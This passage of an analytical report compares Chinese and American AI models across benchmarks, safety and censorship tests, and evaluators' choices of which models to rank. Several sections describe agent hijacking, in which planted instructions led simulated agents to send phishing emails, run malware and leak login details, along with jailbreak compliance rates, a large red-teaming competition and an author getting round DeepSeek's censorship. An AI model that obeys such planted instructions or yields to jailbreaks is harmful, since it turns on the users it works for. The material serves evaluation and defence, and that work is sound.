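Two OpenAI models led on the translated questions, while Alibaba's and DeepSeek's led on the native ones by at least five points. Because the language was the same, the content of the questions or the models' familiarity with them must explain much of the change. Chinese models may know more about the subjects in regional exams, or their developers may have trained them on more Chinese exam papers, possibly including these. GLM-4.5 showed the opposite pattern, so not all Chinese models have this advantage. GPT-5.4 mini's translated score is unreliable because about one in six of its replies contained no readable answer and the researchers excluded those.

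A further experiment suggests that wording was not the cause. The researchers had a DeepSeek model rewrite 119 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content. OpenAI's models gained 2.4 points and the Chinese models 2.5, excluding GLM-4.5, whose answers were mostly unreadable in this format. Neither gain was clearly different from zero.

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) measured how well translated questions can stand in for local ones in Nordic and Baltic languages. It ranked 29 models on translated MMLU and on tests written in each country, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.89 for Swedish university entrance and professional exams, which means that about 94% of pairs of models came out in the same order on both tests. For a test of facts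 about Sweden it was 0.51, or about 75% of pairs. That test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so its format may explain part of the difference.

### The same models in both languages

The best-known bilingual ranking comes from the University of Hong Kong's business school. Li, Jiang and Liu (2025), in *AI Development and Innovation*, tested 16 models in English and 14 in Chinese, all from mid-2024 or earlier. Software marked the questions with fixed answers, and native or native-level speakers rated the rest. Nine experts chose the weights for the overall score, which were about 41% for language skills, 32% for subject knowledge and 27% for safety.

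In English, GPT-4 Turbo came first and Baidu's Ernie-Bot 4, the highest-ranked Chinese model, came fifth. In Chinese, Ernie-Bot 4 came first and GPT-4 Turbo second. The rankings changed more further down the list. Ernie-Bot 4 was the only Chinese model that beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in English, but at least seven beat it in Chinese.

However, the two rankings used different questions. The English subject test drew on American school tests and MMLU, and the Chinese one drew on Chinese entrance exams and CMMLU. Ernie-Bot 4 came first mainly because of the subject test. On Chinese language skills, the raters put GPT-4 Turbo first, GPT-4 second and Ernie-Bot 4 close behind. On role-playing and similar advanced tasks, the three GPT models beat every Chinese model. As in the comparison with INCLUDE, most of the Chinese models' advantage came from Chinese exam questions.

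Later tests at the same school, all in Chinese, show that difficulty also matters. In August 2025, HKU Business School's *AI Reasoning and on Chinese Tasks Takes Centre Stage* (2025) ranked ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro first of 36 models for reasoning, with GPT-5 close behind. In October, HKU Business School (2025) reported that American models generally led on harder reasoning tasks.

SuperCLUE also tests in Chinese, and American models have led it for at least two years in a row. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.1 first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second and DeepSeek-V3.2 third in the November 2025 ranking. A year later, Google and OpenAI held the top two places. If testing in a developer's home language gave its models a large general advantage, it should have shown up in these rankings.

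CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder English version of MMLU, and on OpenAI's translation of the original MMLU into 14 languages. Kimi came third of seven on both tests, though every model scored lower on the multilingual one. The four Chinese models fell by 4.8 to 7.1 points, Claude Opus 4 by 6.4, OpenAI's gpt-oss by 7.8 and GPT-5 by only 2.1. The tests differ in difficulty, so the drops don't measure the effect of language alone. CAISI also published a single average for all the languages, which could hide an advantage in Chinese.

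Arena needs no translation because users write their own questions in whatever language they like. A ranking based only on votes on answers to Chinese questions is a useful check, but it needs many votes. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes to list a model, and with that number a rating is uncertain by roughly 20 points either way and the difference between two such ratings by about 30. The American lead on the overall list in March 2026 was 39 points, so a modest change between languages would be hard to detect. People who write in Chinese may also ask about different things, so a change in the ranking might not be due to language alone.

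### Do automated judges prefer a language?

Many tests with open-ended answers use an AI model as the judge. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, studied four such judges on 419 pairs of answers where the better answer was already known. An AI model translated each pair into Chinese, with instructions to preserve any mistakes, and the judges saw both versions.

| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that changed |
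|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% |

All four judges, including the Chinese one, were less accurate in Chinese. The share of changed verdicts seems less alarming given that, even in English, swapping the order of the two answers changed 9.3% of DeepSeek's verdicts and 13.6% of Claude's.

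Yin also showed the judges the same answer in English and in Chinese, where the right verdict is a tie. They chose a tie 82% to 98% of the time. Otherwise, they favoured the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku picked it in 15.0% of cases and the English version in 2.6%. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found stronger preferences in other models. When the question was not in English, some judges almost always preferred English answers, while others preferred answers in the language of the question. An evaluator therefore has to check the particular judge it uses. Research that Yin cites also found that model judges may favour long answers or answers they wrote themselves, which would help developers whose models write in a similar style.

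As one check, the Hong Kong researchers compared human raters' rankings on Chinese language tasks with those of a specially trained GPT model, and the two were largely similar.

### A better bilingual test

In a fairer test, native Chinese speakers would write half of the questions and native English speakers the other half. Human translators would then put each half into the other language, so any awkwardness from translation would affect both versions.

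*FirmCORe* (2026), a benchmark about possible partnerships between companies, has part of this design. It has the same 2,805 pairs of companies and the same answers in both Chinese and English, so researchers can compare a model's results case by case. But all the questions were originally in Chinese. An AI model translated them into English, and people checked only the fields flagged for review.

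Bilingual experts should check that both versions of each question have the same meaning, the same correct answer and equally natural wording. They should also mark questions that need local knowledge, so the evaluator can report those separately. Several experts should review each question, because they may disagree about whether it needs local knowledge. In the Nordic and Baltic study, all three annotators agreed on whether a question was culturally specific in 91% of cases for Estonian but only 65% for Norwegian.

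Statistical analysis can then find questions that the experts missed. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 small open-weight models on translated exams. They used questions whose difficulty ranking hardly changed between languages to align the English and Chinese difficulty scales, then looked for questions that were still much harder or easier in one language. On MMLU, 26.1% of the Chinese questions differed significantly in difficulty from the English originals.

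Averaged over six languages, the method flagged 45.1% of questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, against 23.5% in the humanities, so mathematics and science were not safer to translate by this measure. Evaluators therefore have to check individual questions even in subjects that seem universal, although the same study found that the overall order of difficulty was more stable for science.

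Dhar and colleagues compared languages, not developers. Finding questions that favour one country's models is harder, because few frontier models have equal overall ability. With 12 such models on each side, a question that half of all 24 solved would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level only if at least nine of the 12 successes came from one side. In a test of 1,000 questions, dozens could reach that threshold by luck. Comparing groups of similar questions, such as all those on Chinese law, would give clearer results than testing them one by one.

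The evaluator should correct a flagged question if the translation is wrong and drop it if it has leaked. If it favours Chinese models because it concerns Chinese traffic law, the question is still valid but belongs in a separate score for local knowledge, which would matter a good deal to a company choosing a model for use in China.

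## Can safety and censorship be scored by one standard?

A safety score measures how often a model behaves as the evaluator thinks it should, so the evaluator must first decide what the right behaviour is. Chinese and American evaluators can easily agree on some of those decisions. Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants an AI agent to hand over its user's passwords because a stranger hid an instruction in an email, so evaluators can compare the two countries' models on that almost as they would on mathematics. Political speech is harder to score by one standard, because Chinese law requires some of the refusals that a Western evaluator would call censorship.

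### What the law asks of a model

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the main provisions. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before launch. Companies have to enforce the rules themselves, and the internet regulator can fine them or shut them down. A Chinese developer whose model won't discuss a jailed dissident may therefore be following the law.

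The Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's content decisions, applies a very different standard in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It starts from international human rights law, which strongly protects political criticism, and treats a model's refusal to criticise a government as a possible harm to the user.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the Chinese research institute CAICT noted that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

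Grades for whole companies have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) failing grades overall. The institute, an American non-profit, acknowledged that it was scoring companies on norms such as self-governance and information-sharing, which matter less in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese firms rely less on voluntary rules because the state already regulates them. No Chinese company made the top three in the institute's December edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), but reviewers praised some practices that Chinese regulation requires, including content labels and incident reports. A company can lose marks on such an index for having no voluntary policy on something its government already requires.

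### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published the best-known official comparison of safety in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the planted instructions 12 times as often as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often an agent will fail, since it could mean 12% compared with 1%, or 60% compared with 5%.

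CAISI also sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a published way to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests, and the American models complied with 8%.

These figures describe models from 2025, and CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 had different results. CAISI tried 31 published hijacking attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to devise new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. The second test covered only one kind of attack goal.

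GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, with or without a published jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks to build a working software attack when no bad intent was stated, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. CAISI measured only whether models answered the biology questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

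So the 94% figure should no longer be used to describe Chinese models in general. It would also be wrong to assume that GLM-5.2's improvement extends to DeepSeek, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 2025 results on ability and price are out of date too, because V4 Pro has replaced the models tested then.

American models can be hijacked too. In a public competition that CAISI analysed with UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, though some models were hijacked far more often than others.

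In its July 2026 safety tests, CAISI kept the public filters on for the American models and added none to the Chinese ones, so the comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to host GLM-5.2 itself. It is less useful to someone using Z.ai's chatbot, since the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, as CAISI warned. People who have downloaded a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether, so the results show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts.

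### Agreement with the Party line

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI also tested for what it called Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. It asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS, and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Party's positions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives DeepSeek V3.1's rate as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

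In December 2025 CAISI published a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi K2 Thinking, which is the average percentage of Party talking points that a model agrees with in its answers. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so comparing the 26% with V3.1's 12% can't show that censorship was increasing.

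CAISI's score measures how often a model repeats official talking points, so it may miss censorship by omission. Because a refusal contains no talking points, a model that never answered would look less censored than one that recited the official position, unless CAISI handles refusals separately.

To measure refusals, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

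The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. Switching to English reduced refusals, but by less than the difference between Chinese and American models. CAISI's scores for Kimi depended much more on language, perhaps because CAISI measured something else or because the models were newer. Most of the models Pan and Xu tested date from 2023. They caution that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the rules took effect.

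A model may also know more than it normally tells users. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek says Xi Jinping is a dictator* (2025) reports that R1 called Xi a dictator and described forced labour in Xinjiang after the author got round its censorship, and argues that this challenges the view of DeepSeek as a propaganda machine. The result shows that the developer had not removed the information from the model, but it is weak evidence about what an ordinary user would see.

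### A matching test for Western models

All of CAISI's political questions were about China. An American model that repeated misleading claims by the US government would lose no marks, so the test can't show whether Western models have a slant of their own.

A matching test would use equal numbers of false or misleading claims from each government. One American example is the claim that Iraq held stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons in 2003. Experts from several countries would agree in advance on which claims were false, and every model would answer in both languages. The evaluator would then publish four rates for each model, one for each government's claims in each language. This test would detect only false statements, so it would miss slanted answers that are true but leave out the other side.

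The Oversight Board's study comes closest to testing both sides alike. In March 2026 it asked eight American models and two from DeepSeek for protest flyers and mocking limericks about the leaders and governments of ten places. Five punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). On average the models refused 14% of requests about the freer places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board gives both rates for eight models:

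| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's models behaved much like Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more requests about the restrictive places than any other model in the table. Claude wrote all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump but none of the five against Xi Jinping. The Board could not tell whether training data, deliberate tuning or something else was responsible, and warns that the reasons models give for refusing are unreliable.

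The Board's separate table on Taiwan seems to have some labels in the wrong order. Its rows for DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI don't match the rates in the text, but they would if the labels were reordered. If so, DeepSeek V3.2 refused 25% of requests about Taiwan and 2.6% of those about the other four free places, whereas the table shows 5% and zero. Claude's figures are consistent, at 47.5% for Taiwan and 7.5% for the others.

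The study is also limited as a test of slant because the Board asked its questions only in English and chose restrictive countries partly using ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation. A Thai official might argue that a model which declines to mock the king is respecting Thai law. The Board answers that such laws breach human rights standards and that the user in its test was in Australia.

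Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, avoided defining a neutral answer, so their method can show that two models differ but not which of them is biased. In late 2024 they had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, so there is no single "Western slant" to measure.

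Developers also test their own models. Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on a test of political even-handedness that the company wrote. Since Anthropic also sells the model, the score needs an outside check at least as much as CAISI's figures do.

### How to count a refusal

American models can also pick up Beijing's positions. *State media control influences large language models*, a study in *Nature*, found text scripted by the Chinese state in a public training dataset. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 such texts, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's almost 80% of the time (Osmonbekov 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). They also asked commercial models the same questions in English and Chinese. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions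 in 84% of cases for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, tested ten Western chatbots and DeepSeek on false pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. It found that the results differed by language, and attributed this to the Chinese state's influence over Mandarin-language websites.

The *Nature* researchers have since run their comparison on newer models in an online *Model Audit*. They ask 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions in six nations, each in English and Chinese. After machine translation, a panel of AI judges picks the more favourable answer in each pair. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in at least one language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%.

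In the original study the researchers sent refusals to the judges like any other answer, and a refusal usually lost to a real answer in the other language. In the new audit they drop any question that the model refused in either language. The choice can reverse a result. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English but refuses 20 of them in Chinese, and the judges find the Chinese answer more favourable in 48 of the other 80 pairs:

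| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Share of pairs in which the Chinese answer is more favourable |
|---|---|
| Left out | 48 of 80, or 60% |
| Counted as losses for the Chinese answer | 48 of 100, or 48% |

If the model had refused the 20 questions in English instead, counting refusals as losses would give 68 of 100. Leaving refusals out avoids these swings, but models probably refuse the most sensitive questions, so the remaining ones make the model look milder than it is.

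V4 Pro and Gemini would tie in a ranking by refusals alone, but they differ in what they say about China. When the researchers compared the models' answers with each other, V4 Pro was the most pro-China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Its score in the comparison between languages was 0.59, close to the 0.5 that would mean no difference. This small difference is not reassuring, because even its English answers call China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy".

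Researchers don't agree on what a refusal is. The Oversight Board counted evasions as refusals, such as a balanced essay in reply to a yes-or-no question or a limerick with no criticism in it. Pan and Xu searched for stock phrases in short replies, so they would have counted the essay as an answer. An evaluator should publish refusals, evasions and false answers separately, and show the final score with and without refusals.

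### "American vs. adversary AI"

In CAISI's 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more modest in its disclaimer, which the trade publication MeriTalk quotes: including a model does not assert its "superiority over any other model", and the measurements have known limitations. The results covered one Chinese developer, which is too little evidence for a verdict on foreign AI.

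Politics influenced what CAISI measured, although Lutnick's language doesn't change the measurements. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and to look for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. That explains why it tested for CCP narratives and has published no equivalent test for Washington's. MeriTalk pointed out that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have narrowed the safety gap.

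Supporters thought the results were clear. One, quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), said the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models. Critics went further than The Decoder, which suspected a political agenda. According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a popular forum thread called the later evaluation of V4 Pro "a hit piece", largely because of its private tests. CAISI's main safety tests are also private, so the same complaint applies to them.

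Two of CAISI's later findings would not help a campaign against Chinese AI, which suggests that the agency doesn't simply write what its minister wants. It reported that no published attack hijacked GLM-5.2 and that Kimi K2 Thinking was "relatively uncensored" in English.

### Chinese tests of both sides

CAICT's 2026 safety assessments were open to Chinese companies that registered for them, as ChinAI reported, and led to certificates. They are closer to an approval scheme than to an international comparison.

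Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, tests both Chinese and Western models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on safeguards in the first round, for the third quarter of 2025. Honesty was weak across the board, with only four models above 80 on a test called MASK. The safeguards result supports CAISI's broad finding from the same year, and national bias is unlikely to explain it, since Concordia is Chinese and the two leading families are American.

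Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* summarises the first-quarter 2026 results as better safeguards against misuse but no progress on the risk of losing control of AI systems. In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Western evaluators use similar risk categories, and China's AI regulator has also begun to warn about loss of control and biological misuse, so a common standard looks achievable on those subjects.

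Governments also test models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members include Singapore, Japan, the EU, the UK and the US, has run several joint exercises since late 2024. The British and American institutes worked together on the hijacking competition and on the July test of Kimi K3's hacking skills. China's counterpart to these institutes is a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it did not appear set up to test frontier models itself.

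## Which evaluators leave models out, and what reasons do they give?

Evaluators' published reasons for leaving models out are mostly practical, such as running short of time or being unable to get a promise that their questions would stay secret. Evaluators have left out American models as well as Chinese ones for these reasons. No oversight vendor appears to have published a policy against ranking Chinese and Western models together.

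In the clearest refusal on record, the ARC Prize Foundation declined in June 2026 to run its verified tests on an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. ARC Prize has also skipped individual model settings, as in its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a dated log of the models METR has measured, but explains how it chose them only in general terms.

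| Date | Evaluator | What it left out | Published reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to May 2026 | METR | Every Chinese model after Kimi K2 Thinking | None specific to these models; limited capacity in general | METR |
| May 2026 | METR | Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 | None specific to these models; limited capacity in general | METR |
| June 2026 | ARC Prize | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic would have stored the questions for 30 days | *Claude's Benchmark Problems* |
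| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Part of their usual hacking tests, for Kimi K3 | The way Moonshot hosted the model | Their joint assessment |
| July 2026 | ARC Prize | Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort on ARC-AGI-3 | Short testing window | ARC Prize |

### ARC Prize's rules

To test a closed model on its semi-private puzzles, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to a company that could keep them. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* therefore requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, a contractual promise not to store the prompts and answers. Because an outsider can't easily check that a company has deleted something, ARC Prize also tries to build trust with the labs' researchers and leaders. It watches for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private puzzles, and it releases a new version of the test about once a year.

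The promise is easier to get for an open-weight model, because if the developer won't give it, an evaluator can rent the model from an inference provider that will. Running the largest models in-house would take a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more accelerator chips. ARC Prize spends at most $10,000 on a run.

Inc. Russia reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offers paying customers a mode without data storage. An evaluator would still have to decide whether to rely on that promise.

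ARC Prize also requires commercial services to have more than $10 million a month in gross revenue. It reasons that a company with many paying customers needs a model that is good at more than puzzles. A small company has more to gain from one impressive score, and ARC Prize has noted that start-ups use their results to raise money.

The threshold is a rough substitute for evidence of honest training. ARC Prize's founders concluded that Google's training data for Gemini 3 Deep Think included plenty of ARC material, even though ARC Prize treats Google as a trusted company. The threshold can also exclude honest small developers from any country. It is unclear how strictly ARC Prize applies the threshold, because the criteria can change and ARC Prize does not promise that every model already on its leaderboard meets them.

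In a different part of its policy, the rules for outside researchers who submit their own systems, ARC Prize says it rarely verifies a submission that would send its puzzles to an "untrusted API". It does not define the term or name any company or country.

Beyond these rules, ARC Prize chooses models at its own discretion. It says it can't test everything because of cost, staff time and the need to limit how many companies see the puzzles. Some of its donors are AI labs, but it says donations don't affect what it tests. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab. A panel of academics reviews the policy but not every result. These safeguards are better than those most evaluators publish, but they don't let outsiders find out why ARC Prize left out a particular model.

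ARC Prize does not exclude all Chinese developers. Of the 38 entries in its *Results* for models released between 9 June and 20 November 2026, four are from DeepSeek and one each from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai.

### Qwen 3 Max Thinking and Claude Fable 5

ARC Prize left out Qwen 3 Max Thinking, a closed model from Alibaba. ARC Prize's testing policy doesn't mention the model, so we can't tell from it which rule, if any, was responsible. Alibaba's later Qwen 3.8 Max is also missing from the results list, although the smaller Qwen3.8-27B is on it. That doesn't prove ARC Prize never tested Qwen 3.8 Max, because the list also omits GLM-5.2, which ARC Prize scored in June.

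The reason for Fable 5's omission is much clearer. When Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, it required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize refused to expose its private puzzles on those terms, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing them over. The Batch reported that some other evaluators also held back private questions.

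Epoch AI did publish FrontierMath scores for Fable 5, although FrontierMath's problems are also mostly private. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of 87% on the first three difficulty levels and 88% on the hardest. Epoch AI and Anthropic may have agreed on special terms, so publishing the scores doesn't mean that Epoch AI was less careful than ARC Prize.

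ARC Prize's omission was temporary. It now scores Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and has also scored Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The list dates models by their release, so it doesn't show when ARC Prize tested them. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic waived the storage requirement.

While ARC Prize had no score for Fable 5, its figures probably made the American frontier look a little weaker than it was. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, about four points below Fable 5's eventual score. GPT-5.6 then reached 92.5% in July, so the effect was small and lasted about a month.

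Evaluators who did test Fable 5 found that Anthropic's filters blocked some questions about hacking, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. They could count each blocked question as a failure or accept an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model Anthropic offered as a substitute. Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, tried both. On GPQA-Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.2% when Opus answered the blocked questions, and 94th with 55.6% when those questions counted as failures.

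Vals AI's overall score for Fable 5 fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, so someone who read only the overall ranking would not have noticed that the choice mattered. Counting blocked questions as failures in a comparison of ability would favour Chinese open-weight models if the evaluator ran them without added filters.

### METR's choice of models

METR added Kimi K2 Thinking to its log on 19 November 2025. By 8 May 2026 it had added eight more American models but no more Chinese ones. It had covered Chinese models more regularly before Kimi K2 Thinking, starting with DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025. That summer it tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models and found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work on their own about as well as leading models from late 2024.

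METR tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record. It prioritizes models whose results will help assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own, and sometimes tests others for research or out of curiosity. Once a model is public, METR publishes any estimate it can stand behind. It has not said how these priorities apply to Chinese models.

Limited capacity is a plausible constraint because each evaluation takes a lot of work. METR first adjusts the tools and instructions on a small set of tasks, then gives the model six attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. METR has to restart some runs when software breaks, and people check the runs that may involve cheating. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR,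 the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Before testing an open-weight model, METR has to find a host that promises zero data retention and runs the model correctly and reliably, since a badly configured host can lower the model's scores. This makes most leading Chinese models more work to test than a closed American model, but METR doesn't cite it as the reason it skipped any of them.

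The log records METR's coverage only up to May. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's newer measurements of public models.

The shortage of Chinese models in METR's data also affects estimates based on that data, such as Mozilla's 4.4-month gap for open-weight models. Unless METR tested more Chinese models over the summer, the newest one in its data was Kimi K2 Thinking, which was more than ten months old when Mozilla updated its report in mid-September. In that case, Mozilla's estimate for the latest Chinese models would be a projection.

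METR's estimates are also too imprecise to rank closely matched models. Writing for METR, a lead author on the original time-horizon paper gave Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. Its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because their errors tend to go in the same direction. Even so, the author saw little reason to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The same caution applies to a small gap between a Chinese model and an American one.

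### Arena and other evaluators with wider coverage

Arena doesn't need secret questions, because its users write their own. It accepts a model if its weights are public, if developers can use it through a documented service with public prices, or if anyone can reach it in a widely available product. It also accepts some models shortly before release. Nationality plays no part in these rules, so a closed Chinese model with a public service qualifies. That may be one reason a ByteDance model could be the top Chinese entry on Arena in March, while ARC Prize's results since June include no ByteDance model.

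Arena's rules still exclude some important models. Claude Mythos Preview did not qualify as publicly available because Anthropic offered it only to selected users. Arena also removes a model if its service becomes unavailable within 30 days of launch. Read literally, that rule applied to Fable 5, which a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw within days of launch. The order, rather than a decision by Arena, would then have removed an American model from the ranking.

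Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop or withhold the score, so a developer can't pull out after seeing poor early results. Developers can, however, withdraw unreleased models before Arena publishes anything.

Commercial evaluators have tested Chinese models too. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 at long hacking tasks but had no confirmed successes on FrontierCyber, the harder set. Surge AI, which sells data to AI developers, ranks Chinese and American models together in a leaderboard published with *DAYJOB*, its group of tests of professional work such as tax and healthcare.

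METR and Apollo Research, which both supply oversight, have studied Chinese models. An oversight vendor that hasn't published an international ranking may never have considered one, so the lack of a ranking isn't evidence of a policy against publishing one.

A vendor could have a good statistical reason not to rank models using data from its own customers. Suppose two coding agents each misbehave in 1% of easy sessions and 5% of hard ones. If 80% of the first agent's sessions are hard but only 20% of the second's are, the vendor will record misbehaviour in 4.2% of the first agent's sessions and 1.8% of the second's. The first will look more than twice as bad, although the two are equally reliable. If customers use expensive American models for difficult jobs and cheap Chinese ones for routine jobs, a ranking by nationality would be biased against the American models in the same way. The vendor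 could correct this by running both models on the same tasks.

### How missing models change a ranking

Most headlines about the gap compare the best American score with the best Chinese score. If some models are missing, the comparison is between the best models that the evaluator managed to test. The error is:

measured gap = true gap + C − W

C is the number of points by which the best Chinese model beats the best Chinese model tested, and W is the same figure for American models. Neither can be negative, so leaving out Chinese models can widen the measured American lead but not narrow it, and leaving out American models can narrow it but not widen it. W was about four points for a few weeks because Fable 5 was absent from ARC Prize's tests.

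Surge AI's leaderboard shows how large C could be. It has scores for several Chinese models that are missing from ARC Prize's list:

| Chinese model | Surge AI's score | On ARC Prize's list since June? |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 21.4% | Only GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 20.3% | Only Qwen3.8-27B |
| Hy4 Preview | 18.3% | No |
| Kimi K3 | 13.4% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.9% | Yes, in an August version |

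GPT-6.1 Sol scored 22.0% on the same leaderboard, 0.6 points ahead of GLM-5.3. If Surge AI had tested only the two Chinese models at the bottom of the table, GPT-6.1 Sol's lead would have been 8.6 points. This is only one test, and the models could easily rank differently on ARC-AGI-2, but the example shows that leaving out a model can matter more than most of the differences in settings that evaluators worry about.

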